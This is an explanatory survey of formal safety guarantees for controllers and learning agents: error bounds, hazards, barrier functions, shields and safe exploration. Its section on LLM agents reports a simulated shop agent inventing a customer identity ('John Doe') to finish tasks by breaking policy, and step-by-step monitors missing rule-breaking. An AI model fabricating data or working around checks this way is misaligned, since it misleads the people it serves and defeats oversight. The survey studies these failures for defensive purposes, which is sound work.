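Both bounds cover the worst case for where errors occur. When someone wets the floor of cell 2, η is 0.02 and the long route takes four steps, so $H\eta$ is 0.08, while the true loss is 0.0004. A lemma in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) weights the error in each state by how often the policy visits it. The robot leaves cell 2 only once per trip, so applying the same idea to the route lowers the bound to 0.02. That is still fifty times the true loss, because a fall takes two slides in a row. It makes sense to use $H\eta$ as a quick screen and to rerun the proof with the new probabilities when the result is too weak.

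The argument with two robots still works if the real system has a memory, as long as the error stays below η after every possible history. It therefore covers random bumps on at most one step in 10,000, but not a player who times a push for cell 5, because the push brings η close to 1.

The choice of distance also matters. Bian and Abate examine a weaker definition of closeness, which compares only the chances of moving into whole groups of similar states. A long row of states can count as one group if each is almost like its neighbour, even if the two ends behave in opposite ways. For any tolerance above zero, two starting states can therefore count as close even though one is certain to reach a target within two steps and the other has no chance of doing so.

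### Horizons without an end

A hazard is the chance of failing at a given step after surviving all the earlier ones. With a constant hazard of one in a million, the chance of failure within a million steps is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1{,}000{,}000}$, or 63%. A controller that acts ten times a second takes a million steps in 28 hours, and it is certain to fail if it runs forever.

Over an infinite horizon, even a tiny model error at each step can eliminate a safety guarantee. Tkachev and Abate (2012), in *Characterization and computation of infinite-horizon specifications over Markov processes*, start with a process that can stay in a safe set forever with probability 1. At each step they add a chance δ of a random jump that sometimes lands outside the set. For every δ above zero, the probability of staying safe forever drops to 0.

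Some guarantees over an unlimited horizon are less fragile. Chatterjee (2011), in *Robustness of Structurally Equivalent Concurrent Parity Games*, shows that the result changes continuously with errors in the transition probabilities, provided the model has the right set of possible transitions. If that set is wrong, the result can jump by 1.

Suppose a robot waits beside a pit for a lift. At each step, the lift arrives with probability 0.01 and the robot slips into the pit with probability 0.0001. The robot eventually falls with probability 0.0001/0.0101, or about 0.0099. If the chance of slipping doubles, this rises to 0.0196. The wait lasts about 100 steps, so the increase is close to $H\eta$ with $H = 100$. Now suppose the lift never comes and the model rules out slipping. In the model, the robot never falls, but if the real chance of slipping is one in a billion per step, it is certain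 to fall eventually.

Chatterjee argues that engineers often know which transitions are possible and have to estimate only their probabilities. That is plausible for a machine in a cage. In a building open to the public, transitions that nobody listed are the main concern, and a single one can void a guarantee that covers all future time.

A region that the system cannot leave gives better protection. *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* (Wu, Ong and Xue, 2026) studies systems with known dynamics and random disturbances from a known, bounded set. It proves that some starting state has a positive chance of staying safe forever if and only if the safe set contains a region that no possible disturbance can push the system out of. The paper's method computes such a region, then uses samples to show that the system probably reaches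 it without an accident. On the grid with cell 2 wet, cells 3 and 6 form such a region for the long route, because no slide can put the robot in the pit once it gets past cell 2 to cell 3.

The total risk can also stay bounded if the hazard falls fast enough. If the hazard at step $t$ is $0.01/t^2$, the sum over all steps is $0.01\times\pi^2/6$, so the chance of ever failing is below 1.7%. A hazard of $0.01/t$ falls too slowly, so the chance of failure is 13% within a million steps and failure is eventually certain.

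It is hard to tell from records whether a hazard is really falling. Suppose half of a robot fleet works in buildings where 10% of robots break down each day, and the other half works in buildings where 1% do. The fleet's hazard is 5.5% on the first day. After thirty days without repairs, most of the robots still working are in the easier buildings, so the fleet's hazard is about 1.5%, although no robot has become less likely to break down.

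The same problem affects measurements of AI agents. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), Toby Ord proposed that an agent has a constant hazard, or chance of failing, for each minute a human would need to do the task. This predicts that the longest tasks an agent completes 80% of the time are about a third as long as the longest it completes half the time. Ord later concluded that the hazard probably declines as a task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that the usual curve of success against task length cannot establish such a decline, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks with constant hazards can produce the same curve.

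Repeated runs of the same task are more informative. Zhao compares how often one run succeeds with how often two runs both succeed, using data from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. For five frontier models in one release of the data, the comparison is evidence against a constant or falling average hazard, under assumptions that the data cannot verify. In the next release, the result depends on how METR obtained the human completion times. A good record among a system's surviving runs does not justify putting a term like $1/t^2$ into a safety proof.

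### Errors that feedback corrects

In control theory, some errors do no lasting harm because the controller keeps correcting them. Let $h$ measure how safe the system is, for example the robot's distance in metres from a line in front of the pit. The robot is safe while $h \geq 0$. Suppose its controller ensures that

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \geq -\alpha h$$

for some α above zero. The robot may approach the line, but it has to slow down as it gets closer and can never cross it.

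Now let a disturbance, such as wheel slip, reduce $h$ by up to $d$ metres per second, so that $dh/dt \geq -\alpha h-d$. At $h=-d/\alpha$ the right-hand side is zero, so $h$ can fall no further. A robot that starts safe therefore keeps

$$h \geq -\frac{d}{\alpha}$$

for as long as it runs. With α = 2 per second and $d$ = 0.1 metres per second, it crosses the line by at most 5 centimetres. If the slip doubles, the limit is 10 centimetres. The designer can draw the line that far in front of the pit, and the robot will never fall in.

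*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) develops this property, called input-to-state safety, in a more general form. Engineers already added safety margins for sensor errors and delays, but Kolathaya and Ames found no existing method for estimating how large the margins had to be.

A controller that is safe without disturbances does not automatically have this property. Their example is a system with state $x$ and control input $u$, where

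$$\frac{dx}{dt}=-x+x^2u$$

and $x$ must stay at or below 2. Setting $u=0$ is safe, since $x$ then shrinks towards zero. But if a constant disturbance of 1 enters through $u$ when $x=2$, $x$ grows without limit. Choosing $u=-x^2$ instead keeps $x$ at or below $2+d^2/4$, where $d$ is now the largest disturbance to $u$. That is 2.25 for a disturbance of 1, and 2.01 for one of 0.2.

The general theorem applies only to disturbances below a stated cap, because the condition on $h$ may hold only near the safe set. The guarantee weakens gradually as disturbances grow toward the cap, and is void above it. The cap also explains why input-to-state safety can last forever, while a guarantee that allows a small chance of failure at each step cannot. The controller can correct a slip of at most 0.1 metres per second every time it happens. A violent shove with a one-in-a-million chance at each step is small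 only in probability, and it will almost certainly happen over enough steps.

### Where the error bound comes from

All these formulas need a value for η or $d$, which usually comes from samples. If an event has probability $p$ at each trial, the chance of not seeing it in $N$ independent trials is $(1-p)^N$, which drops to 5% when $p$ is about $3/N$. So if $N$ trials pass without the event, we can say with 95% confidence that its probability is at most about $3/N$. For example, a million miles without a failure supports an upper limit of about three failures per million miles.

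For the long route, the model predicts that each move takes the robot to the cell it aims for, so η for a cell is the chance that a move from it misses. To show that η is at most 0.0001 for cell 2, the robot has to make 30,000 moves from that cell without a miss. The other cells on the route need their own samples. Any shield that learns its transition probabilities from data also needs its own samples.

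Substituting $3/N$ for $\eta$ in $H\eta$ gives a total risk bound of $3H/N$ over $H$ steps. Keeping this bound at or below 1% requires $N \geq 300H$, so the amount of testing needed grows in proportion to the horizon. Guaranteeing one year of operation through failure-free testing alone would take 300 years of testing. A company could instead test 300 robots for a year, but only if their failures are independent and their buildings are like the one where the robot will work.

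Samples cannot establish a firm ceiling on a disturbance either. If 30,000 measurements of wheel slip all stay below a ceiling of 0.1 metres per second that the designer chose beforehand, the chance of exceeding it is at most 0.0001 per measurement. That chance accumulates over the horizon like any other hazard. A firm ceiling has to come from a physical limit, such as the top speed of a motor.

The rule also assumes that the process has not changed since sampling. Wu and colleagues make the same assumption, since their guarantee relies on independent samples from one fixed distribution. Total variation distances obey the triangle inequality, so

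$$\eta_{\text{deployment}} \leq \eta_{\text{sampling}}+\eta_{\text{change}},$$

where the first term on the right is the model's error when the samples were taken and the second is how far the world has moved since. After 30,000 clean moves from a dry cell 2, the first term is at most 0.0001 at 95% confidence. If a cleaner then starts mopping the cell, the second term is 0.02, and no number of samples from the dry floor will reduce it.

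## Shielding an agent whose environment may change

A proof about one policy must be redone whenever the policy changes. A shield avoids this by checking the agent's actions while it runs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put a shield. A shield placed before the agent gives it a list of safe actions to choose from, while one placed after the agent replaces any unsafe action it chooses. Both are built from a model of the environment, so a wrong model can make them useless.

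### How to build a shield

The mine pump is a standard test problem for programs that generate controllers. The controller switches a pump on and off to keep a mine from flooding, but running the pump in methane could cause an explosion. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) uses this problem to study shields whose model turns out to be wrong. Alshiekh and colleagues' method has five steps when applied to the pump.

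1. Write the specification. If the water is high, the pump must run at the next step. If methane is present, the pump must be off at the next step. A tool translates these rules into an automaton, a small machine that follows events and enters an error state when a rule is broken.
2. Write an abstraction, which is a coarse model of what the environment can do. Here, two steps of pumping always bring the water down, and high water and methane never occur together. The abstraction needs no probabilities, but it has to allow everything that the real environment can do.
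3. Combine the two into a safety game. At each step the environment picks any readings that the abstraction allows, and then the controller picks an action. The controller loses if the specification reaches its error state.
4. Compute the winning region, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing forever. Start with all the states that are not errors, remove those from which the environment can force the game out of the set, and repeat until nothing more drops out.
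5. In each state, allow only the actions that keep the game in the winning region.

The resulting shield for the pump fits in a table.

| Reading now | Allowed at the next step |
|---|---|
| Neither | Pump on or off |
| High water | Pump on |
| Methane | Pump off |
| Both | Nothing, since the abstraction excludes this case |

The fourth step matters more when danger builds up over time. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a tank that must stay below 100 litres. Its valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and has to stay open for at least three seconds, during which the outflow may be zero. Opening the valve could therefore add 6 litres, so the shield blocks the agent from opening it whenever the level is above 93 litres.

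Alshiekh and colleagues prove that, as long as the environment conforms to the abstraction, the shielded system never violates its specification and always has at least one allowed action. They also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, blocking an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then cause a violation whatever the agent did next. The theorem assumes that the environment can be modelled as an MDP and that the abstraction is correct. It also takes for granted that the sensor readings are correct and that every action passes through the shield.

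The guarantee doesn't depend on how the agent chooses its actions, so it holds even if someone retrains or replaces the agent, or if the agent is trying to cause an explosion. The shield has to stay on, however, because an agent that never experiences the consequences of an unsafe action has little reason to avoid it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) trained agents to play a two-player version of Snake. In most of their experiments, agents that had trained with a shield behaved less safely without it than agents that had never had one.

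### When methane and high water coincide

Suppose the water is high and methane then seeps in. One rule requires the pump to be on and the other requires it to be off, so no action satisfies both. The shield's behaviour is then undefined, as Georgescu and colleagues put it, and depends on how someone programmed that case.

In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the controller wins any run that contradicts the abstraction, for the same reason that "assumptions imply guarantee" is true when the assumptions are false. For the water tank, they merge all such cases into a single "paradise state" from which the controller always wins. A pump shield built this way would allow every action once the two readings coincided, including running the pump while methane is present. It would still allow every action after the water had dropped, because the game never leaves the paradise state.

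The guarantee for both rules together therefore no longer holds. A guarantee for the methane rule alone would have survived, because switching the pump off is always possible and always satisfies the rule. A shield for that rule needs no assumption about when methane appears or how the water behaves, although the mine may flood. When judging a shield, it helps to look for rules that some action can satisfy whatever the environment does. A shield can enforce these rules even through changes that nobody listed, provided the sensors keep working.

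### Setting a limit on risk

Many environments have no perfectly safe action, so designers set a limit on risk instead. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, present a software library for building such shields. In one of their examples, the shield allows an action if the probability of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps is at most 0.05. To calculate this risk, the library assumes that the agent takes the action and then behaves as safely as possible:

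$$\text{risk}(s,a)=\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\;p_{\min}(s',\,h-1).$$

Here $P(s'\mid s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ leads from state $s$ to $s'$, $h$ is the horizon, and $p_{\min}$ is the lowest risk that any policy can achieve from $s'$ in the remaining steps.

The limit applies to each decision separately, so an agent can take the permitted risk repeatedly. On the nine-cell grid, a robot in cell 5 slides into the pit on 2% of its moves. Moving from cell 5 to cell 2 has a risk of 0.02, since the robot could then walk safely to the goal. Moving back to cell 5 also has a risk of 0.02, because the robot will have to leave that cell again. A robot that shuttles between the two cells never takes an action with a risk above the limit of 0.05. But in 15 steps it leaves cell 5 seven times, so its chance of falling is $1-0.98^7$, or 13%.

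The library can also treat other players as adversaries who choose the available action that is worst for the agent. The guarantee then covers any strategy those players might use, including ones they learn later, as long as the model contains all their actions. If a player who could push the robot one cell learns to push it two, the guarantee no longer holds.

Sometimes every available action exceeds the risk limit, and the shield then allows only the least risky one. Könighofer and colleagues warn that this can happen when a shield looks only a few steps ahead. Their shield builds its model at runtime from the current positions of all the agents, which suits large or changing environments, but it can detect a trap too late to avoid it. The calculation also isn't guaranteed to finish within a set time, so the agent must be able to wait.

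Users of Pranger and Könighofer's library still have to supply the model and write the function that translates the agent's observations into states of that model. The risk calculation does not check this function, and most of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in verified systems were in interface code of this kind.

### Allowing for a range of models

Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, address two of these problems, the repeated use of the same risk limit and the need for exact probabilities. Their shield gives the agent a violation budget for the whole run. It also replaces each transition probability with an interval and assumes an adversary picks the worst value in it.

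Let $y$ be the budget in the current state, and let $v(s')$ be the budget that the agent would have left in the next state $s'$. The agent may take action $a$ only if

$$\max_{\mu}\sum_{s'}\mu(s')\,v(s')\;\leq\;y,$$

where $\mu$ ranges over all the next-state distributions that the intervals allow. Each $v(s')$ must be at least the lowest risk achievable from $s'$ against the adversary, which is 1 in the pit. (The full method also allows the agent to randomise.)

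Suppose the shuttling robot has a risk budget of 0.05 and the slide probability is known to be 0.02. Its first move out of cell 5 uses 0.02 of the budget, so the most it can keep for cell 2 is 0.03/0.98, or about 0.031. A second visit to cell 5 leaves about 0.011. A third would need at least 0.02, so the shield blocks it. The total risk of falling is $1-0.98^2$, just under 4%.

Suppose the slide probability comes from 500 test moves, 10 of which ended in a slide. The best single estimate is still 0.02, but a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.01 to 0.037. The robust shield uses the upper end, 0.037, so it allows one visit to cell 5 and blocks the second. A shield that used the single estimate would allow two visits. If the true probability were 0.03, two visits would carry a 5.9% risk, which exceeds the limit.

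The soundness theorem states that every policy the shield allows keeps the probability of a violation within the initial budget, whatever the adversary does. A second theorem extends this guarantee to the real environment, provided that the intervals contain the true probabilities. If the interval for each of the $\psi$ transitions has a chance $\tau$ of missing the true probability, all the intervals are correct with probability at least $1-\psi\tau$. For 95% confidence in a model with 1,000 transitions, $\tau$ must be 0.00005, which makes each interval considerably wider.

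The adversary can choose a new value at every step, based on everything that has happened so far. The guarantee therefore also covers a floor that gets wetter during the day, or a person who adjusts the wetness to trip the robot, as long as the slide probability stays inside its interval. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues introduce intervals to handle uncertainty about a fixed environment, but this protection against change may be just as useful in deployment.

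More data weakens that protection. After 100,000 moves with 2% slides, the interval would shrink to about 0.019–0.021. The shield would allow two visits again, and a rise to 0.03 would fall outside the interval. A designer who expects change should widen the intervals by as much as the probabilities might plausibly move. If the probabilities move a small distance $\eta$ beyond the widened intervals, the guarantee weakens by at most $H\eta$ over $H$ steps.

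Unseen transitions are harder to deal with, because the intervals cannot prove that an outcome is impossible, however many samples there are. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues therefore assume either that the designer knows which transitions exist or that every existing transition has at least some known minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, seeing no slide in about 370 moves from a cell is enough to rule out sliding there at 95% confidence. But the 1% minimum would be wrong in a building where one move in a thousand ends in a slide.

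The experiments compare robust shields with point-estimate shields, which use the single most likely value of each probability. They test two versions of each of three simulated tasks, with between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state and action. The point-estimate shields often earned high rewards, but at small and moderate sample sizes they often missed the required safety level. The robust shields always met that level. With too few samples, the method could not produce a robust shield, which is better than producing an unsafe one.

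The evaluation is small, with safety measured on 15 episodes and results averaged over three random seeds. Fifteen episodes without a violation show only that the failure rate is below about 18%, at 95% confidence, and 45 such episodes would lower that bound to 6%. The observed failures are good evidence that point estimates can fail, but the case for the robust shields rests mainly on the theorem. All the samples came from a simulator of the same environment in which the agents were tested, so the experiments did not test a change in the environment.

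### Repairing a shield during operation

No interval would have helped the mine pump, because its model was wrong about what could happen at all. Georgescu and colleagues' adaptive shield changes the rules themselves when this occurs:

1. A checker compares events with the assumptions. When methane and high water appear together, it pauses the agent.
2. A learning program weakens the assumptions until they allow what happened. Here it can simply drop the one about methane and high water.
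3. A synthesis tool checks whether the controller can still guarantee the original rules. It can't, since they now conflict.
4. The tool produces a strategy by which the environment could force a violation, and the learning program weakens the rules until that strategy no longer succeeds. The pump now has to run only if the water is high and there is no methane.
5. The tool builds a new shield from the new assumptions and rules, and the agent continues.

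Georgescu and colleagues trained agents in a simulated mine where the two hazards never coincided, then tested them in a mine where they could. The static shield in this comparison enforced both rules when possible and let the agent's own action through when the rules conflicted. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian have no shield and learn during training to keep violations below a limit. Success is the share of episodes that satisfied the rules, and rewards closer to zero are better.

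| Method | Success in training | Success in deployment | Reward in deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static shield | 1.00 | 0.00 | −747 |
| CPO | 1.00 | 0.01 | −780 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 1.00 | 0.01 | −691 |
| Fixed controller built from the repaired rules | 1.00 | 1.00 | −1,018 |
| Adaptive shield | 1.00 | 1.00 | −765 |

The first three methods had succeeded perfectly in training, but this did not help them when the two hazards began to coincide. The fixed controller complied but earned much less because it could not learn to pump early when electricity was cheap.

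The second test used Seaquest, an Atari game in which a submarine rescues divers and has to surface before its oxygen runs out. The original model assumed that the submarine used one unit of oxygen per step, but in the test, consumption doubled once the level fell to 48. The static shield failed in every episode. The adaptive shield never let the oxygen run out and earned an average reward of 59. CPO and PPO-Lagrangian also succeeded every time, but their very cautious policies earned only 20 and 22. Learned caution can therefore survive a change in the rules, but it didn't in the mine pump test, and a designer couldn't have predicted that failure from the training results.

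### What a repair preserves

Georgescu and colleagues prove that the repaired assumptions allow the observed events, that a controller can follow the repaired rules when those assumptions hold, and that neither the assumptions nor the rules become stricter. The theorem doesn't require the new rules to be useful. The search tries smaller changes first, but if those fail, it uses a rule that is always true and so forbids nothing.

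The theorem also does not determine which rule should be weakened. Weakening the methane rule would have resolved the conflict just as well, but Georgescu and colleagues weakened the high-water rule because they judged pumping in methane to be highly dangerous. A designer who relies on automatic repair should decide in advance which rules the repair must never change.

The success rates measure compliance with the repaired rules, so a score of 1.00 doesn't mean that the mine stayed dry. In the simulation, methane lasts four steps on average, and up to 2 units of water can flow in at each step. During an average methane episode, the water could rise from the high-water mark of 10 to the maximum of 18, and the adaptive shield would still score 1.00. In Seaquest, the success rate counts only the oxygen rule, so it was unaffected when the shield dropped two of its goals for rescuing divers in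 the repair that Georgescu and colleagues print.

Another version of the mine pump adds the goal that high water must always recede eventually. This goal is impossible to guarantee if methane can stay forever, so Georgescu and colleagues add an assumption that the methane always eventually clears for two steps in a row. No finite record can show that this assumption is false, because the methane might still clear later. The checker can warn that a long time has passed, but it can't detect a violation and trigger a repair.

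Repair also starts only after an assumption has failed. For the pump this is early enough, because the new shield can switch it off at the next step. In Seaquest, it depends on when the change happens. The submarine rises 4 units of depth per step, so it needs 23 steps to surface from the maximum depth of 92. With 48 units of oxygen, it can just reach the surface at the doubled consumption rate, using 46. But the original shield would let it stay at that depth until it had 24 units left. If consumption doubled then, the submarine would run out after 12 steps, about halfway up, and no repair could save it. Likewise, if someone dug a pit in cell 2 of the grid, the change might go undetected until the robot fell in.

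Finally, a repair can only use variables that the designer included. The Seaquest model already had a variable for a faster rate of oxygen use, and the repair removed the assumption that this rate would not occur. If the submarine had started leaking, a model that tracked only oxygen and depth could not have represented the leak, and the checker might not have detected it. Repair is therefore limited in handling changes that nobody foresaw. If designers can foresee a change well enough to name it, they can often build the right shield beforehand. In Seaquest, a shield built that way also succeeded in every episode and earned 76.

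After a repair, a weaker guarantee replaces the original one and holds until something violates the new assumptions.

### Leaving numbers open in the proof

Sometimes a designer knows the form of the physical laws but not the numbers in them. In *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) prove safety once for a formula with symbols in place of the unknown numbers, then let the system fill in bounds on those numbers as it runs.

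Their main example is a train at position $x$ with speed $v$ that must stop before a point $e$. It accelerates at rate $A$, brakes at rate $B$, and makes a new decision at least every $T$ seconds. The shield allows it to accelerate only if

$$x+vT+\frac{AT^2}{2}+\frac{(v+AT)^2}{2B}\leq e.$$

The first three terms give the train's position after accelerating for $T$ seconds, and the last is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 metres per second, with $A$ = 0.5, $B$ = 1 and $T$ = 1, it may accelerate only if at least 231 metres remain.

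If a train's real braking rate is unknown, the shield uses the lowest rate consistent with its measurements so far. With a guaranteed rate of 0.5 metres per second squared, a train travelling at 20 metres per second needs 400 metres to stop. If measurements raise the guaranteed rate to 0.8, it needs only 250 metres, so the shield can let it drive faster for longer. Feng and colleagues also require proofs that each rule for updating the bounds is statistically valid.

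This works well when the designer starts with little knowledge of an environment that doesn't change. The train's response to its controls must be linear, with fixed coefficients, and the measurement noise must have a known distribution. Because the system replaces a bound only when the new one is tighter, a shield that learns the train's braking rate on dry rails will keep using that rate when the rails are wet and the train can no longer achieve it. The guarantee then no longer holds, even though the proof of the formula is still correct.

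Another version of the example does allow for change, with a track whose slope varies by no more than a known amount per metre. If the slope's effect on acceleration is at most 0.1 at one point and can grow by at most 0.001 per metre, then fifty metres further on it is at most 0.15. The bound loosens as the train moves and tightens again with each new measurement. A designer might handle brake wear the same way, by letting the bound loosen over time, if engineers could establish how fast brakes can wear.

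### Shields for language-model agents

An agent that uses a language model to send emails, edit files or change bookings is much harder to shield than a pump. Computing a winning region requires a model of how the environment can respond to every action, and nobody has one for the internet or a company's customers. Most systems therefore check each action, or a few at a time, against a set of rules.

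*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing safety rules for LLM agents. It finds that runtime monitoring is the most mature approach, but its guarantees cover only single steps or short horizons because a monitor can't assess actions the agent has not yet generated. Verifying a whole plan in advance avoids this problem but requires a fixed, finite workflow, and most deployed agents plan as they go.

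A shield can enforce its rules perfectly, but the rules themselves are often wrong. When language models translated task descriptions into a formal planning language on one benchmark, up to 96% of the translations had valid syntax, but only 25–34% had the right meaning. Dantas and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence for seven of the field's nine main claims as "very low", mostly because each claim rests on one or two studies in narrow settings.

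*The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026) claims that blocking unsafe steps does not ensure that an agent completes its task safely. The study tested two small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-4-9B, on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop. A verifier, the same language model with a different prompt, checked each proposed action against the company's policy. After three rejections in a row, the system let the last proposal through, though this happened in only 28 episodes.

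In the simulated shop, the verifier intercepted 94.1% of GPT-OSS-20B's rule-breaking proposals, but the agent completed only 0.6% of tasks both correctly and safely. It completed another 20.9% by breaking the rules. Most violations involved invented identifiers. In one run without a verifier, a customer was reluctant to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The shop accepted this, and the task counted as a success.

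This study's results don't show that enforcement reduces safe completion, although Dantas and colleagues list it as evidence that it does. Without the verifier, GPT-OSS-20B completed 0.0% of the shop tasks safely. Across both models and both domains, the rate of safe completion rose slightly with the verifier or stayed at zero. The verifier rarely helped the agents find a safe way to finish, and they used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens with it.

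Stronger models may do better when the system helps them find an alternative. Dantas and colleagues describe Agent-C, which steers a model towards a permitted action as it writes its response. With GPT-5, compliance rose from 83.7% to 100% and task performance from 66.1% to 70.6%. This is one study in closed retail and airline settings, but it shows that enforcement doesn't have to make an agent less useful.

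An interception rate is a poor substitute for a guarantee. If a filter catches each unsafe proposal independently with probability 0.94, there is a 46% chance that at least one of ten unsafe proposals gets through. There is also no proof that a prompted language model will maintain that rate when users or tasks change.

Sah and colleagues propose replacing part of the verifier with ordinary code that rejects any call using an identifier that did not appear in an earlier tool result. Like the rule against pumping in methane, this rule needs no model of the environment, because the agent can always decline to make the call. It would hold for new customers, new tasks and a new model, as long as every call passes through the check and the record of earlier results is accurate. It would not stop the agent from using a real identifier that belongs to the wrong customer.

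## Limiting harm while an agent learns

A shield needs a model or a set of rules before the agent starts. If nobody can supply either, the agent has to learn which actions are dangerous, and it may do harm while it learns. The usual way to limit this harm is to give the agent a budget for it.

### A budget for average harm

A constrained MDP is an MDP with a cost for unsafe events as well as a reward. The agent looks for the policy π with the highest expected reward $J(\pi)$ among those whose expected cost stays within a budget $d$:

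$$J_C(\pi)=E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big]\leq d,$$

where $c_t$ is the cost at step $t$ and γ is the discount factor. If a catastrophe costs 1 and nothing else has a cost, a budget of 0.01 per episode permits one catastrophe in every hundred episodes.

Discounting permits even more harm. With γ = 0.99, a catastrophe at step 500 counts as only $0.99^{500}$, or about 0.0066, so a policy certain to cause one at that step is within the budget.

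Lagrangian methods turn the constraint into a penalty. The learner maximises $J(\pi)-\lambda(J_C(\pi)-d)$, raising λ while the cost $J_C(\pi)$ exceeds the budget $d$ and lowering it when the cost falls below. Achiam, Held and colleagues note in *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) that some methods of this type provably converge to policies that meet the constraint. The proofs do not cover the policies the learner uses before converging. If λ starts too low, the learner will exceed the budget, and λ rises only in response to that excess.

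Constrained policy optimization (CPO), the method Achiam and colleagues propose, aims to keep every policy near the budget during training. At each update, it estimates from samples how a small change in the policy would affect reward and cost, then picks the best change whose estimated cost fits the budget. A parameter δ limits how much the policy can change at once. In the worst case, the new policy's cost is

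$$J_C(\pi_{\text{new}})\leq d+\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where ε is the most that following the new policy for one step, and the old one afterwards, can change the expected cost from any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the second term is 1,400ε. To keep the overspend below 0.01, ε would have to be below 0.000007. Achiam and colleagues also derive a stricter update that never exceeds the budget if the first policy is within it, but its steps are too small to be practical. CPO enforced the constraints successfully in their simulated robot tasks, but for a rare catastrophe the proved bound is usually too loose to help.

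Some algorithms provably never exceed the budget, even though they start without knowing the costs. They need a policy already known to cost less than the budget, periodic resets, and costs that the agent can observe (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024, *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*). The gap between the known policy's cost and the budget lets the agent explore (Liaw and Plaut, 2025, *Learning When Not to Learn*). For example, if the budget is 0.01 per episode, the known policy costs 0.004, and no policy costs more than 1, the agent can try an unknown policy in 0.6% of episodes and stay within the budget. Because the budget limits only the average cost, one of those trials can still be a catastrophe.

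A guarantee about average cost weakens gradually as the environment changes. If a catastrophe can happen at most once per episode, the $H\eta$ bound applies to the undiscounted cost, so a change of 0.0001 in the transition probabilities could add 0.01 to the cost over 100 steps, doubling a cost of 0.01. Larger changes can be ruinous. In the mine pump test, CPO and a Lagrangian method failed in nearly every episode once methane and high water occurred together.

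### Working outwards from a known safe set

Other methods are designed to avoid every unsafe action, including during training. The agent starts with a few actions known to be safe and assumes that similar actions have similar results.

Suppose a robot carrying a tray of glasses has to find out how fast it can drive. Let $f(v)$ be its safety margin at a speed of $v$ metres per second, with the glasses falling if $f$ drops below zero. The designer assumes that $f$ changes by at most 2 for each metre per second, and the sensors measure $f$ to within 0.1. At a speed of 0.5, the robot measures a margin of 0.6, so the true margin is at least 0.5. Even if the margin shrinks at the maximum rate, the robot can go 0.25 metres per second faster before it reaches zero. Every speed from 0.5 to 0.75 is therefore safe, although the robot has tried only 0.5. At 0.75 it measures 0.4, which extends the safe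 range to 0.9.

Now suppose the tray starts to resonate at 0.8 and the margin drops at once to −1. The earlier measurements are unchanged, so the robot still treats every speed up to 0.9 as safe and drops the glasses when it tries 0.85. No measurement below 0.8 could have revealed the drop. A single jump of unknown size voids the guarantee, but errors in the assumed slope weaken it gradually. If the true limit on the slope is 2.2, slightly steeper than the designer assumed, the margin at 0.9 could be as low as $0.3-2.2\times0.15=-0.03$, and a buffer of 0.03 would restore the guarantee.

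SafeOpt tunes settings safely by using a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts a value and an error bar for every untried setting. The error bars are wider further from the settings already tried. The agent tries only settings whose whole error bar is on the safe side. This guarantees safety with a stated probability, provided the true function is as smooth as the model assumes.

*Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) extends the approach to a rover exploring an unknown map. The rover must also be able to return, because a crater floor can be flat enough to drive on while its walls are too steep to climb. This version assumes moves have no randomness. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (2026) allows random moves, and its simulated robots, starting in a known safe region, consistently reached their goals without crossing the safety threshold.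 *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (2017) uses a statistical model of the dynamics to certify stability, meaning that a controller will return the system to its target from anywhere in a certain region.

All of these methods need some prior knowledge. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) represents this knowledge as a set of possible next states for each state and action. Like the abstraction behind a shield, this set must include the actual next state. Without such a model, safe exploration is "almost impossible", because the agent can only discover unsafe transitions by making them.

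*Confessions of a Masked MDP* (2026) calculates how much reward an agent can lose when it learns only by trial and error. In its example, an agent chooses among $N$ actions, only one of which is valid, and a wrong choice ruins the episode. Trying one action reveals nothing about the others. In the worst case, any learner given at least $N$ episodes loses, on average, at least $N/4$ episodes' worth of reward. With 100 actions, that is at least 25 episodes' worth. This loss may be acceptable on a test track, where a robot starts afresh each episode.

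### Two doors

Most learning guarantees assume either that episodes reset or that the agent can get from any state to any other. *Optimal Variance-Dependent Regret Bounds for Infinite-Horizon MDPs* (2026) explains that, without resets, an agent needs a structural assumption of this sort for its average regret per step to shrink towards zero. In the classic lower bound, regret grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{DSAT}$ for $S$ states, $A$ actions and $T$ steps. The diameter $D$ is the largest expected number of steps between any two states by the best route, and it is infinite if there is even one state the agent can't leave.

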